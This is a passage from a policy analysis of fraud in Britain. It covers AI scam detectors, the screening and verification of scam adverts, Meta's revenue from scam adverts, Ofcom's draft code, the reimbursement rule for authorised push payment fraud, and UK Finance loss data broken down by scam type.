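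Scams are probably much more common among calls from unknown numbers than among payments, so a larger share of warnings would be correct from a detector on a phone than from an equally accurate one at a bank. As an invented example, suppose one call in 100 from unknown numbers is a scam, and a detector catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. About 45% of its warnings would be correct. If roughly one payment in 10,000 were a scam, less than 1% of warnings from a bank's detector with the same accuracy would be correct.

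Detectors should work best on bank and police impersonation, since no real bank asks a customer to move money to a "safe account". They may do much worse on romance scams, which all the moderation tools in Gressel and colleagues' tests missed. A scammer who has coached the victim to distrust the bank can also coach them to ignore the phone's warnings or turn the detector off. A randomised trial could measure how often this happens.

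Scam-baiting bots make scams more expensive to run by wasting scammers' time, rather than protecting a particular victim. The British network O2 introduced one in 2024 that posed as an elderly woman called Daisy, and said it had kept some callers on the line for 40 minutes.

If scam compounds employed 300,000 people for 12 hours a day, using up a tenth of their time would take 540,000 bot calls of 40 minutes every day. The bots' numbers would also have to be on the lists that scammers call. Bots do little harm to a worker who has 100 written chats open at once, and even less to criminals who use automated callers, because each side would then be paying only pennies to run its software.

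A bot that talks to scammers may be more useful for the information it collects than for the time it makes them waste. If it persuades a scammer to say where the money should go, a bank can investigate that mule account before a real victim pays into it.

### Screening adverts

Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in Britain lose money each year after engaging with a fraudulent advert. Ofcom (2026) puts their losses at more than £200m. Generative AI has made such adverts cheaper and easier to produce, and some platforms offer advertisers AI tools that could also help criminals.

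Users cannot be relied on to recognise fake adverts. Ofcom showed people a fake advert in which a public figure repeatedly said that he did not do adverts, and 23% still thought it was genuine.

Platforms use AI to search for such adverts before and after they appear. One method looks for celebrities' faces, and could have caught Alan's advert, which showed a television presenter. According to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*, face recognition more than doubled the number of fraudulent adverts that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, detected during tests. In UK Finance's trial with a major platform, shared intelligence raised detection by 30%.

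We can't infer much from these gains about how many scam adverts remain. A platform that had caught 10 of every 100 scam adverts would catch 13 after a 30% improvement and miss 87, while one that had caught 70 would catch 91 and miss nine. But both results suggest that existing tools were missing many scam adverts. A detector that catches 30% more from the same flow of adverts must have been missing at least 23% of the scams before, and one that catches twice as many must have been missing at least half.

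Meta removed 134m scam adverts in 2025 but did not publish the accuracy of its detectors. The total is hard to interpret because a removed advert may have reached nobody or a million people.

Screening also depends on how the platform sells its advertising. The largest platforms mostly run their own advertising systems, so they can see an advert and the account behind it before anyone else does. Some space is sold through chains of outside companies, in which case the platform may not know who the advertiser is.

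### Checking the advertiser

A criminal can change an advert in seconds, so checking who placed it may work better than checking its content. Firms need permission to advertise most financial products in Britain, so platforms can check whether an advertiser has it. In the process Ofcom describes, the platform would ask for the advertiser's name, registration number and contact details and compare them with the public register of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. It would then send a code to an email address at the registered firm's domain, because scammers often quote a real firm's registration number while linking to a copy of its website.

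Three pieces of evidence suggest that this check works:

- The FCA says that financial scam adverts on Google initially fell by nearly 100% after Google restricted them to authorised firms and adverts those firms had approved, in 2021.
- Taiwan's digital ministry reported a 96% fall in scam investment adverts after a law required platforms to verify financial advertisers. Ofcom warns that the ministry did not give its definitions or baseline, so part of the fall could reflect changes in detection or reporting.
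- A Reuters reporter submitted the same invented high-return investment advert to Facebook in two countries without declaring it as financial. Facebook approved it in Britain but blocked it in Australia until the reporter could show a licence.

The first two findings measure adverts, not money lost, and criminals may have moved to other platforms. British investment scam losses fell from £172m in 2021 to £114m in 2022, which fits with Google's change having some effect, but they reached £222m in 2025. The Reuters test used a single advert, but it compared two countries on the same platform, which rules out many other explanations. A criminal will not declare a scam as financial advertising, so the platform has to recognise it first. Ofcom expects this to require automated detection because platforms carry too many adverts for people to check them all.

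General identity checks on every advertiser would also reach fake shops and other scams outside finance. Google has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*. Such checks are not enough alone, because criminals can hijack an honest advertiser's account or forge documents with AI. Google still suspended 39.2m accounts in 2024, most before they had shown any adverts.

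### Who earns and who pays

A platform earns money when it shows a scam advert, while the victim and the banks usually bear the loss. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16bn, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods (carried by Gulf Times as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*). Meta also estimated internally that its platforms showed users 15bn scam adverts a day.

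According to the prize-winning reporting on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. When it suspected fraud but was less certain, it charged the advertiser more. The higher price may deter some scammers, but Meta also earns more from each advert that scammers still buy.

Meta's threshold shows that stopping scams depends on platforms' choices as well as their technology. Suppose Meta's systems give each of 100 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent. If the scores are accurate, leaving these advertisers alone protects about 20 honest businesses and lets about 80 scammers continue. By contrast, the Pay.UK pilot of shared bank scores accepted five false alarms for every scam caught. Questioning a payment is much milder than banning a business, but platforms can also take milder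 steps, such as limiting an advertiser's spending or reviewing its adverts before they run.

Meta called the 10% estimate "overly inclusive" and said that the documents gave a selective view of its work, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures*. Meta also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could reflect a real improvement, but reports are an imperfect measure when many users do not recognise a scam and some who do suspect one do not report it. In Ofcom's research, 45% of those who had not reported a suspicious advert said that reporting seemed ineffective.

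A second set of documents, which Reuters described in December 2025, covers advertiser verification. Meta's analysts expected that verifying every advertiser would significantly reduce scam adverts, but would cost about $2bn to introduce and up to 4.8% of revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On annual revenue of $164.5bn, that is a loss of up to $7.9bn a year, some of it from honest advertisers who found the checks too much trouble. Meta chose an approach described in the documents as "reactive only" and introduced verification where the law required it.

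Liability for scam losses could give platforms a stronger financial reason to verify advertisers. Carrier Management (2025) reports an internal estimate that rules making Meta liable for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3bn, more than the highest estimate of the annual income it would lose by verifying advertisers worldwide.

British banks want platforms to pay towards fraud prevention. Ruth Ray of UK Finance told Computer Weekly that technology firms were making money from fraudulent advertising and should contribute to the partnerships through which the industries share data. Banks have an interest in this argument because they must refund most victims, and they also supply the data on where scams begin. The platforms have cooperated to some extent. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta joined a pilot with banks including HSBC, NatWest and Santander to share intelligence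 on scams.

### What British law requires of platforms

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must already prevent users from encountering fraudulent posts and remove any that appear, as a minister confirmed in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). The Act's separate duties on scams in paid adverts apply only to the largest social media and search services, and no code for them is in force yet.

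Ofcom published a draft code of nearly 40 measures in July 2026 and consulted on it until 2 October. Platforms would have to check that new advertisers work for the businesses they claim to represent, verify financial advertisers, ban those who post scams and test their own AI advert tools for misuse. Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, after which Parliament must approve the code. It also planned to consult separately in autumn 2026 on automated detection, without which undeclared financial adverts could still get through.

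The consumer group Which? says repeated delays will leave people unprotected until at least 2027. Once the code is in force, Ofcom will be able to fine a company up to £18m or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Based on the revenue above, Meta's maximum fine would be about $16bn, close to what the company projected it would earn in 2024 from adverts for scams and banned goods. An actual fine could be far smaller.

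### Ability or willingness

For paid adverts, platforms currently seem to be limited more by willingness than by technology. Facebook stopped an advert in Australia that it approved in Britain, so it had the technology. Ofcom estimates that setting up a platform's connection to the FCA's register would cost about £23,000 to £46,000, excluding running costs and the software that finds financial adverts. No major platform yet has all the measures in Ofcom's draft. Better AI would help, but platforms could stop more scams with the tools they already have.

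Ability would matter more once platforms made full use of those tools. Criminals would then have more reason to hijack verified accounts, disguise what an advert is selling and move to ordinary posts, where there is no advertiser to check. Platforms would need better detection, and criminals could use AI to test their adverts against it.

A phone company trying to stop a romance scam may be unable to see the private messages, and software that can see them may not recognise the danger. Better models could improve detection, but access depends on what people allow software on their phones to read.

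## Reimbursement rules and what they did to fraud

British payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud since the reimbursement requirement took effect on 7 October 2024. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that Britain is the only country with such a rule. Online platforms do not have to repay people who lose money to scams that start on them. The rule changed who bears the loss without giving anyone a new tool, so it can help show how much defenders gain from stronger incentives.

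### What the rule covers

The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff when they pay from one British account to another by Faster Payments or CHAPS. The victim's payment firm must normally refund up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, though it may deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the firm that received the money. Under the voluntary code that most large banks followed from 2019, the victim's bank paid the refund and the receiving firm generally paid nothing.

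Alan lost £9,250. If his bank deducts the full excess, he gets back £9,150, and each firm pays £4,575. But he must claim within 13 months of his last payment. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, cites figures from a claims company whose clients took 18 months on average to report investment scams. These clients may be unusually slow to report, but many investment scam victims will probably miss the deadline.

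A firm can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, a much harder test than ordinary carelessness. The customer must have ignored a clear warning, reported late, failed to answer reasonable questions or refused to involve the police. Firms cannot use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability made it materially harder to resist the scam. In the rule's first year, one firm rejected 28% of claims by value for lack of caution, while most larger firms rejected less than 1%.

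The rule excludes international transfers, transfers between two accounts at the same firm, payments by larger businesses and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also excludes payments between a customer's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the receiving account. If Joan's "safe account" was in her own name, her refund depends on whether her bank accepts that the criminal controlled it.

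The regulator first proposed a limit of £415,000 but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule began. The lower limit has affected few people so far. Only 108 refundable claims exceeded it in the first year, although large investment scams may not have surfaced yet.

### Why refund rates range from 61% to 97%

Published refund rates differ mainly because they use different denominators.

| Rate | Period | Share of what |
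|---|---|---|
| 97% | First year of the rule | Claims in scope of the rule |
| 88% | October 2024 to March 2026 | Money lost in claims that firms accepted as refundable |
| 65% | January to September 2025 | Money consumers lost over Faster Payments, including much that the rule does not cover |
| 61% | 2025 | All money lost to APP fraud, including by businesses and through international transfers |

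The 88% comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which counted £316m returned over 18 months. Consumers made about 438,300 claims in that time and firms accepted 301,500 of them, so the rate excludes almost a third of claims. Some of the excluded claims were disputes about goods rather than scams.

The Payment Systems Regulator cites the 97% in its statement on Frontier's findings but doesn't define it. It may be a percentage of claims or of the money that the rule requires firms to return. The average accepted claim was about £1,190, so a £100 excess alone could take 8% off the money returned, which would explain most of the gap between 97% and 88%.

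The 61% is the share of losses returned, £354.3m out of £576.4m. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* wrongly gives it as a share of victims. The 65% is the best figure for judging the rule, because Frontier calculated the figure for the period before, 54%, in a similar way. Refunds rose from 64% to 73% of losses at firms that had followed the voluntary code and from 16% to 35% at the others.

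### How shifting the loss can stop more payments

A change in who bears fraud losses can raise the share of scam payments stopped even if nobody's software improves, because firms decide how many suspicious payments to check. Suppose criminals persuade people to send 1,000 payments of £1,000 each to accounts at one firm. The firm's model puts 1,000 incoming payments in its highest risk band, of which 300 are scams, and 4,000 in the next band, of which 320 are scams. Each check costs £10, and checking stops half of the scams checked.

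Before the rule, the firm bears none of a victim's loss, so it checks only the highest band, to satisfy its regulator. Under the rule, it owes half of each loss. A check in the second band now saves it £20 on average (8% × 50% × £500), so it checks both bands.

| | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments attempted (approaches × share persuaded) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payments checked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
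| Share of scam payments stopped | 15% | 31% |
| Average loss | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Total loss | £850,000 | £690,000 |

Losses fall by 19% with the same model, but the firm now interrupts 4,380 honest payments instead of 700. The result also depends on victims claiming reimbursement. If only half did, each check in the second band would save £10, no more than it costs.

The rules mainly gave firms a new incentive to find mule accounts, and changed their incentive to stop outgoing payments less. Firms in the voluntary code used to pay about 64p for every pound their customers lost. They now refund 73p but recover half of it from the receiving firm, so their own cost has fallen to about 37p. For firms outside the code, the same calculation gives a rise from 16p to about 18p, although the increase on payments that the rule covers must be larger.

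### What Frontier Economics measured

Frontier Economics published its evaluation of the rule as a summary and a technical report on 1 July 2026. Twenty-three firms, which handle about 95% of Faster Payments, supplied monthly data from April 2023 to September 2025. Frontier counted only losses reported within six months of the scam, to make recent months comparable with older ones. It compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, leaving out the months in between, when firms were preparing. A regression adjusted for the rise in scams each summer.

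Losses fell by 21% under the rule, or £6.1m a month (£73m a year). Other reasonable choices of dates and seasonal adjustment gave falls of £5.5m to £7.2m a month. Losses also dropped from £181 to £116 per £1m sent, so payment volumes do not explain the fall.

Scam payments fell from 39,600 to 34,700 a month. Frontier estimated from this that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year, assuming that each scam still involved 1.7 payments. This estimate is less certain because the monthly number of payments had risen to 44,600 by June 2025, above its 2023 peak. Most of the increase was in small purchase and advance fee scams.

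Firms began supplying data in December 2025, before scams from late that summer had had the full six months to surface. The technical report includes those months, but the notes in Frontier Economics' slide presentation, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), give a period ending in June 2025. If the estimate does include the late summer, it probably overstates the fall somewhat.

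The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Frontier instead compared firms by how much fraud they had before the rule, since those with the most stood to lose the most.

| Change in APP fraud as a share of payments | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Money received by criminals' accounts | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or did not fall |
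| Money sent by victims | Fell by 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

This pattern fits the incentive explanation, but some of it would have appeared anyway. A firm can rank among the worst over nine months partly because one gang has found a weakness in its checks, and its rate will tend to fall when that gang moves on. Ranking the firms on 2022 data and measuring the change from 2023 would reduce this problem. Chance is still unlikely to explain falls as large as 94%.

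Other changes also took effect that October. A law letting banks delay suspicious payments for longer came into force on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the rule, and more firms had to adopt Confirmation of Payee. Frontier concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall but says it cannot be definitive about how much. The regulator goes further and attributes the fall in scams to the policy.

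### What firms spent money on, and where AI appears

Twenty of the 23 firms told Frontier that they had increased their own monitoring of outgoing payments since April 2023, and 12 had used outside suppliers. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code expected the rule to raise its losses to £15m or £20m a year. Its chief executive led a review that produced new machine-learning models, a system for holding suspicious payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about 50% below the forecast, although the forecast may have been too high.

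Another such firm generated 207% more alerts a week in 2025 and prevented 193% more fraud by value, so the fraud prevented per alert fell by only about 5%. In the example above, checking more payments with the same model cut the share of checks that found a scam from 30% to 12%. So this firm's detection probably improved too, unless criminals were attempting more fraud.

One large bank spent £3.6m to increase its capacity to prevent APP fraud by 42%. It now detects 53% of scam payments by value before they complete, up 43% since 2021. If that increase is relative, the earlier rate was about 37%. The 53% is one of the few published figures that resemble a prevention rate for APP fraud, but it covers a single bank, and most of the period since 2021 came before the reimbursement rule.

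Some of the new defences needed no AI. One bank added an in-app notice that tells customers whether the bank is really calling them. Together with new detection rules, the notice contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported scams in which fraudsters impersonated the bank.

Frontier does not estimate how much AI helped either side. One firm said it had 33 AI-driven models, but the evaluation does not separate generative AI from older machine learning or measure what any model saved. Frontier mainly cites criminals' use of AI as a reason to think fraud would have grown without the rule. If so, £73m would be an underestimate.

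The size of that underestimate depends on the growth assumed. A fall of £73m, or 21%, implies losses of about £348m a year beforehand. The rule and everything else that changed saved about £108m if losses would otherwise have grown by 10%, or about £56m if they would have fallen by 5%, roughly what consumer losses did between 2022 and 2023.

### Down 21% and up 19%

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4m. This rise and the 21% fall that Frontier reported can both be right, because they measure different things.

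| | UK Finance | Frontier Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | All APP fraud | Consumers' Faster Payments to British accounts |
| Date used | When the bank closed the case | When the victim paid |
| Comparison | 2025 with 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023 |
| Scams that take years to surface | Included once a case closes | Excluded |
| Result | Up 19% | Down 21% |

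The difference in scope explains little. When Frontier used only the part of UK Finance's data closest to its own definition, losses still rose by 20%, from £384m to £461m.

The dates when the scams began matter more. Investment scam losses rose by 40% in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). The increase was about £63m, or two-thirds of the total rise in APP losses. If victims take around 18 months to report, many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule. But Frontier cannot tell whether investment scams fell after October 2024, because too few victims had come forward. It suggests that including late reports would raise the annual saving to £91m, but this assumes slow scams fell as much as quick ones.

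Slow investment cases do not explain all of the rise in losses. When Frontier arranged its own data by claim date, losses in the second half of 2025 were 20% higher than two years earlier. UK Finance's figures without investment scams rose by 21% over the same period. The similar results suggest that the data are sound. Frontier's 20% is probably too high, because Frontier assumed that October to December 2025 would match the summer peak, an assumption that UK Finance's 21% did not need. Some of the rise may come from slow romance claims and the surge in small scams in 2025.

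In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance warned that Frontier's method under-reports romance and investment scams. Newer refund data from the Payment Systems Regulator, which cover only payments made since the rule began, give this some support. Refunds reached a record £72.6m in the first quarter of 2026, although firms closed 6% fewer refundable claims than in the third quarter of 2025. The average refund therefore rose from roughly £970 to £1,240, probably because victims were starting to report larger scams that take longer to discover. The evidence that the rule reduced fraud is thus much stronger for scams that victims discover quickly than for investment and romance scams, where automated conversation should help criminals most.

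### Payments outside the rule

Losses grew quickly on payment routes the rule does not cover. UK Finance reports that international APP losses rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6m, and losses on transfers within one bank rose by 37%, to £9.2m. Frontier counted nearly 18,000 same-bank cases in 2025, up from under 2,000 in 2023. A bank can see both accounts in a same-bank transfer, so these scams should be among the easiest to detect, but the rule does not require the bank to refund victims.

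Criminals may have moved to these routes because firms were watching domestic payments more closely, and most of the people Frontier interviewed thought some had. The timing only partly fits this explanation. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* described a rise in international losses from £25.9m, and the 40% increase in 2025 implies that they reached about £50m in 2024. They therefore almost doubled in 2024, when the rule was in force for less than three months. Firms were already tightening their controls by then, so criminals could have started moving before the rule took effect, but something else may also have been driving the growth.

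Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59m in 2023 to £153m in 2025. They were growing before the rule was final and fell slightly after it took effect. Many firms also included these payments in the data they gave Frontier, so subtracting the whole increase from the £73m would count part of it twice.

Displacement of fraud to international payments could cancel most of the rule's net benefit. Firms spent an extra £44m to £56m a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net gain of £17m to £29m. If Frontier adds to that gain the £18m it estimates for scams not yet reported, and then attributes the entire £39m rise in consumers' international losses to the rule, the result is between a £4m loss and an £8m gain. Frontier still expects a positive result because it thinks fraud would have grown without the rule.

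Which? said the rise in same-bank and international losses highlighted how sophisticated AI-driven scams had become. But more persuasive scams should raise losses on every route. A rise concentrated on the routes the rule leaves out is at least as much evidence that criminals are avoiding the new controls.

### Whether refunds make people careless

People who expect a refund may take less care, which would raise the share of scam attempts that succeed. Economists call this moral hazard. One firm told Frontier that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace now had no incentive to check the seller. Refunds could also tempt people to claim for scams that never happened.

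Most customers can't have relied on the rule in its first months, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey were aware of it. About half of victims had tried to get their money back. Some customers may still have expected a refund from experience. Of people whose bank had refunded them before, 53% were confident that it would refund them if they were scammed again, while 25% of people who had never fallen for an APP scam were confident of a refund. Repeat claimants' share of claims was already rising before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards.

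The regulator points out that firms have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. This is weak evidence that people are careful, because the test for rejection is gross negligence and firms did not record such rejections before the rule.

The growth in small purchase scams is consistent with moral hazard, since people risk £50 more readily than £5,000. But criminals also had reason to favour small payments, because banks rarely stop them. One firm described prevention of such scams as "almost non-existent".

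Customers whose protection improved most are a better test of whether refunds encourage carelessness. Refund rates more than doubled at firms outside the voluntary code, so carelessness should have increased most among their customers. But these firms tended to have the highest fraud rates beforehand, and the firms with the highest rates saw the largest falls in money sent to criminals. Any increase in fraud from carelessness cannot have outweighed the reduction from better controls.

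Firms surveyed by the financial regulators suspected 2,600 false claims a quarter after the rule began, up from 1,500, although the value of these claims rose only from £2.4m to £2.8m. Medium and large firms outside the code accounted for the whole increase. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value as proven false, but several said they often lacked the evidence to reject a claim they doubted. False claims could become more common as more people learn that refunds are available.

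## What British bank data show by type of scam

Frontier's evaluation follows one kind of payment for two and a half years, while UK Finance's figures cover every kind of payment and break losses down by the eight types of scam. The figures can therefore show whether losses grew most in the scams where AI should help criminals most. Comparable figures start in 2020, and each loss appears in the year the bank closed the case.

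| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP losses | £420.7m | £583.2m | £485.2m | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| APP cases | 154,614 | 195,996 | 207,372 | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 |
| Average APP loss | £2,721 | £2,976 | £2,340 | £1,978 | £2,091 | £2,324 |
| Unauthorised losses | £783.8m | £730.4m | £726.9m | £708.7m | £744.2m | £703.4m |
| Unauthorised cases | 2.91m | 2.91m | 2.78m | 2.73m | 3.44m | 3.81m |

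APP losses rose 19% in 2025, almost back to their 2021 level. This was the sharpest rise since the Covid-era boom in scams, according to *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* (Seers, 2026). Consumer prices had risen by more than a fifth since 2021, so losses were considerably lower in real terms. There were 27% more cases than in 2021, but the average loss per case was 22% lower even before adjusting for inflation.

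### Cases and average losses

In 2025 the number of cases rose by 7% and the average loss per case by 11%. Part of the rise in the average came from a shift towards scams with larger losses, mainly investment scams. If the mix of scams had stayed as it was in 2024, the average would still have risen by about 8%, because losses per case also rose for investment, purchase and advance fee scams.

In the first half of 2026 the growth came instead from the number of cases, which rose by 25% on a year earlier while the average loss fell by about 2%. The half-yearly figures below show that neither change was gradual. The first three columns come from UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) and the last from Business Quarter. The fourth is the full-year figure for 2025 minus the first half, and later revisions could move it by £1m or £2m.

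| | H1 2024 | H2 2024 | H1 2025 | H2 2025 | H1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP losses | £229.8m | £254.2m | £257.5m | £318.9m | £316m |
| APP cases | 120,184 | 111,290 | 110,747 | 137,323 | 138,345 |
| Average loss | £1,912 | £2,284 | £2,325 | £2,322 | £2,284 |
| Investment losses | £63.0m | £95.1m | £97.7m | £123.8m | £126.3m |
| Purchase losses | £48.1m | £50.6m | £53.0m | £65.1m | £66m |
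| Advance fee losses | £17.1m | £18.2m | £19.6m | £38.8m | £34m |
| Losses in the other five types | £102m | £90m | £87m | £91m | £90m |

The average loss jumped by 19% in the second half of 2024 and has stayed near £2,300 since. Cases jumped by 24% in the second half of 2025 and have also stayed at the new level. The reported 22% annual rise in losses therefore compares a half-year after the second jump with one before it. Losses in the first half of 2026 were about 1% lower than in the previous half-year. If losses in the second half of 2026 match those in the first, the annual total will be a record of about £632m, but only about 10% higher than in 2025.

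Different scams caused the two jumps. In late 2024, investment losses rose by £32m, more than the whole increase in APP losses. Investment cases rose by only 9%, so most of the £32m came from larger losses per case. In late 2025, purchase and advance fee scams accounted for about 24,500 of the 26,600 extra cases. UK Finance's intelligence suggests that criminals were taking deposits for nonexistent cars and holiday rentals, a practice it counts as advance fee fraud. Such a scam may need only a listing and a short exchange of messages.

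Open Banking's June 2026 monitor found a similar pattern in payments that customers start through third-party services. In the first quarter of 2026, fraud cases on these payments were more frequent but smaller, averaging £676. More than two-thirds were APP fraud. Firms told Open Banking informally that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different.

### Redirection falls and malicious payee fraud rises

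The total combines two opposite trends. Malicious redirection, in which criminals divert a payment meant for a genuine payee, fell from 52% of APP losses in 2020 to 24% in 2025.

| Losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious redirection | £220.3m | £284.2m | £240.5m | £198.1m | £160.1m | £139.3m |
| Invoice and mandate | £68.8m | £56.7m | £49.5m | £50.3m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
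| CEO | £4.8m | £12.7m | £13.4m | £11.6m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Police or bank impersonation | £90.9m | £137.3m | £109.8m | £78.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £67.8m | £57.3m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| All malicious payee | £200.5m | £298.8m | £244.6m | £261.5m | £323.9m | £437.2m |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £64.1m | £67.0m | £85.9m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Investment | £109.4m | £171.7m | £114.1m | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
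| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £31.3m | £36.5m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.1m | £32.2m | £31.3m | £35.3m | £58.4m |

From 2022 to 2025, redirection losses fell by 42% and malicious payee losses rose by 79%. The comparison starts in 2022 because that was the last year before chatbots could have had much effect. The table uses only totals for other impersonation scams because UK Finance's split between personal and business accounts appears to contain an error. Its personal losses for 2020 to 2023 repeat the refund figures.

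Case counts show that the types behaved differently even within a family.

| Change from 2022 to 2025 | Losses | Cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate | −17% | −31% | +21% |
| CEO | −58% | −54% | −8% |
| Police or bank impersonation | −49% | −65% | +42% |
| Other impersonation | −46% | −35% | −16% |
| Purchase | +76% | +50% | +17% |
| Investment | +94% | +48% | +31% |
| Romance | +25% | +74% | −28% |
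| Advance fee | +81% | −12% | +106% |

Cases of police and bank impersonation fell the most, but the average loss per case rose from £6,479 in 2022 to £9,225 in 2025. Victims also made more payments per case. Warnings may have stopped the less persuasive criminals first, leaving those who can keep a victim paying. Criminals may also have chosen richer targets. Better voices or scripts could have helped them take more from each victim, but total losses still halved.

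CEO fraud had the steepest fall in losses, although cloned voices and fake video should be especially useful in this scam. There were only 197 cases in 2025, so a single loss the size of Arup's would have exceeded all the others combined. But losses from business accounts across all types of scam, which would include any surge in executive impersonation, were £75.6m in 2025, close to the £73.3m lost in 2020. Losses from personal accounts rose by 44% over the same period.

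The growth in advance fee scam losses depends heavily on which years are compared. Losses were about the same each year from 2021 to 2023, and most of the 81% growth came in the second half of 2025.

### Unauthorised fraud as a comparison

If AI had made every kind of fraud easier, unauthorised fraud should have grown too, since criminals can use the same tools to write phishing messages and trick people into revealing their passcodes. Between 2022 and 2025 unauthorised cases rose by 37%, while APP cases rose by 20%. But banks reduced the average unauthorised loss by 29%, from £261 to £184, so total unauthorised losses fell slightly. The average APP loss hardly changed.

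Card spending also grew over this period, and card fraud fell from 6.0p per £100 spent in 2022 to 5.7p in 2025. Remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into the account, fell by 36% in value. These falls are consistent with banks being able to cancel a stolen card but not to stop a deceived customer from trying again.

In the first half of 2026, unauthorised cases fell by 17% while APP cases rose by 25%, according to Business Quarter. Some criminals may have switched from stealing passcodes to persuading people to pay, but the evidence is thin. Unauthorised cases fell by more than 300,000 while APP cases rose by only about 28,000, and one half-year may not be representative. Half-yearly unauthorised figures are also less stable than APP figures. The 2025 half-year report gave 33,111 mobile banking cases for the first half of 2024, but the 2026 annual report gives only 20,879 for that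 whole year.

### A 62% rise in attempts

Loss and case figures include only scams that succeeded. BioCatch, which sells detection software to banks, reported that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Together the institutions had more than 100 million accounts, so they probably cover much of the market.

If that figure were right for all British banks, defenders would have improved a great deal. Suppose 10,000 attempts led to 5,000 cases in 2024. A 62% rise would give 16,200 attempts in 2025, which would have led to 8,100 cases at the same success rate. A 7% rise in cases gives only 5,350, so the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen from 50% to 33%.

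If BioCatch counts an attempt whenever its software flags a payment session as a suspected scam, then better or more widely used software would raise the count even if the number of scams stayed the same. A victim who tries to pay three times after being blocked might count as three attempts. BioCatch also benefits commercially if the threat seems to be growing and detection seems to be working.

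Other BioCatch figures are a reason for caution, because the company's counts can evidently rise sharply with little change in the money at risk. BioCatch reported that phishing attempts rose by 140% in 2025 and fraud with stolen devices by 112%. Yet the value of attempted remote banking fraud, which UK Finance calculates from what banks stopped and what customers lost, fell from £409m to £345m. Phishing can also target cards, but the value of attempted card fraud rose by only 8%. BioCatch's figure for reported mule activity rose by 16%, which is closer to the 21% rise in fraudulent APP payments.

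The 62% is therefore stronger evidence of increased criminal activity than of banks becoming a third better at stopping it. It also doesn't show how much of the extra activity used AI.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Each of the following explanations could account for part of the pattern. They make different predictions about which scams should change and when.

| Explanation | What should happen | When |
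|---|---|---|
| Bank tools and public warnings | Redirection falls, with little effect on malicious payee scams | From about 2020, as banks adopted the tools |
| New rules and displacement | Scams move to payments and types with weaker controls | Around October 2024, or shortly before |
| Late reporting and the 2021 peak | Investment and romance losses rise some time after the scams began | Gradually, with the size of the rise depending on the starting year |
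| AI improves long persuasion | Investment and romance scams grow faster than scams that need little conversation | After 2022, with a delay |

### Bank tools and warnings

The timing supports this explanation for redirection scams. The largest banks introduced name checks in 2020, and other firms followed. Losses from redirection scams fell in eight consecutive half-years, from £152m in the first half of 2021 to £67m in the first half of 2025. The decline began well over a year before ChatGPT's release and sped up only modestly afterwards, from about 8% to 11% per half-year.

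Cases of bank and police impersonation also fell by 65%, compared with 35% for other impersonation. This difference is what one would expect if warnings about "safe accounts" worked, because a bank can truthfully tell customers that it will never ask them to move money to one, whereas people do sometimes owe money to a utility or the tax office. Network call blocking and better detection could also have contributed.

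Invoice and mandate scams fit less well. The name check should work better against them than against any other type, yet losses have fallen by only 17% since 2022. One reason may be that the check had much of its effect earlier, since losses fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022. Another may be that businesses bear about two-thirds of these losses, and UK Finance says their regular large payments make a fraudulent one harder to spot.

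The fall in redirection losses may also have ended. They rose from £67m to about £73m in the second half of 2025, and losses from all four types increased. One half-year is too little to establish a new trend, but a late effect of cloned voices would start to appear in these figures.

Better controls explain why losses fell in one family of scams, but they do little to explain why malicious payee losses nearly doubled. They could have limited that increase, but the published figures cannot show by how much.

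### Rules and displacement

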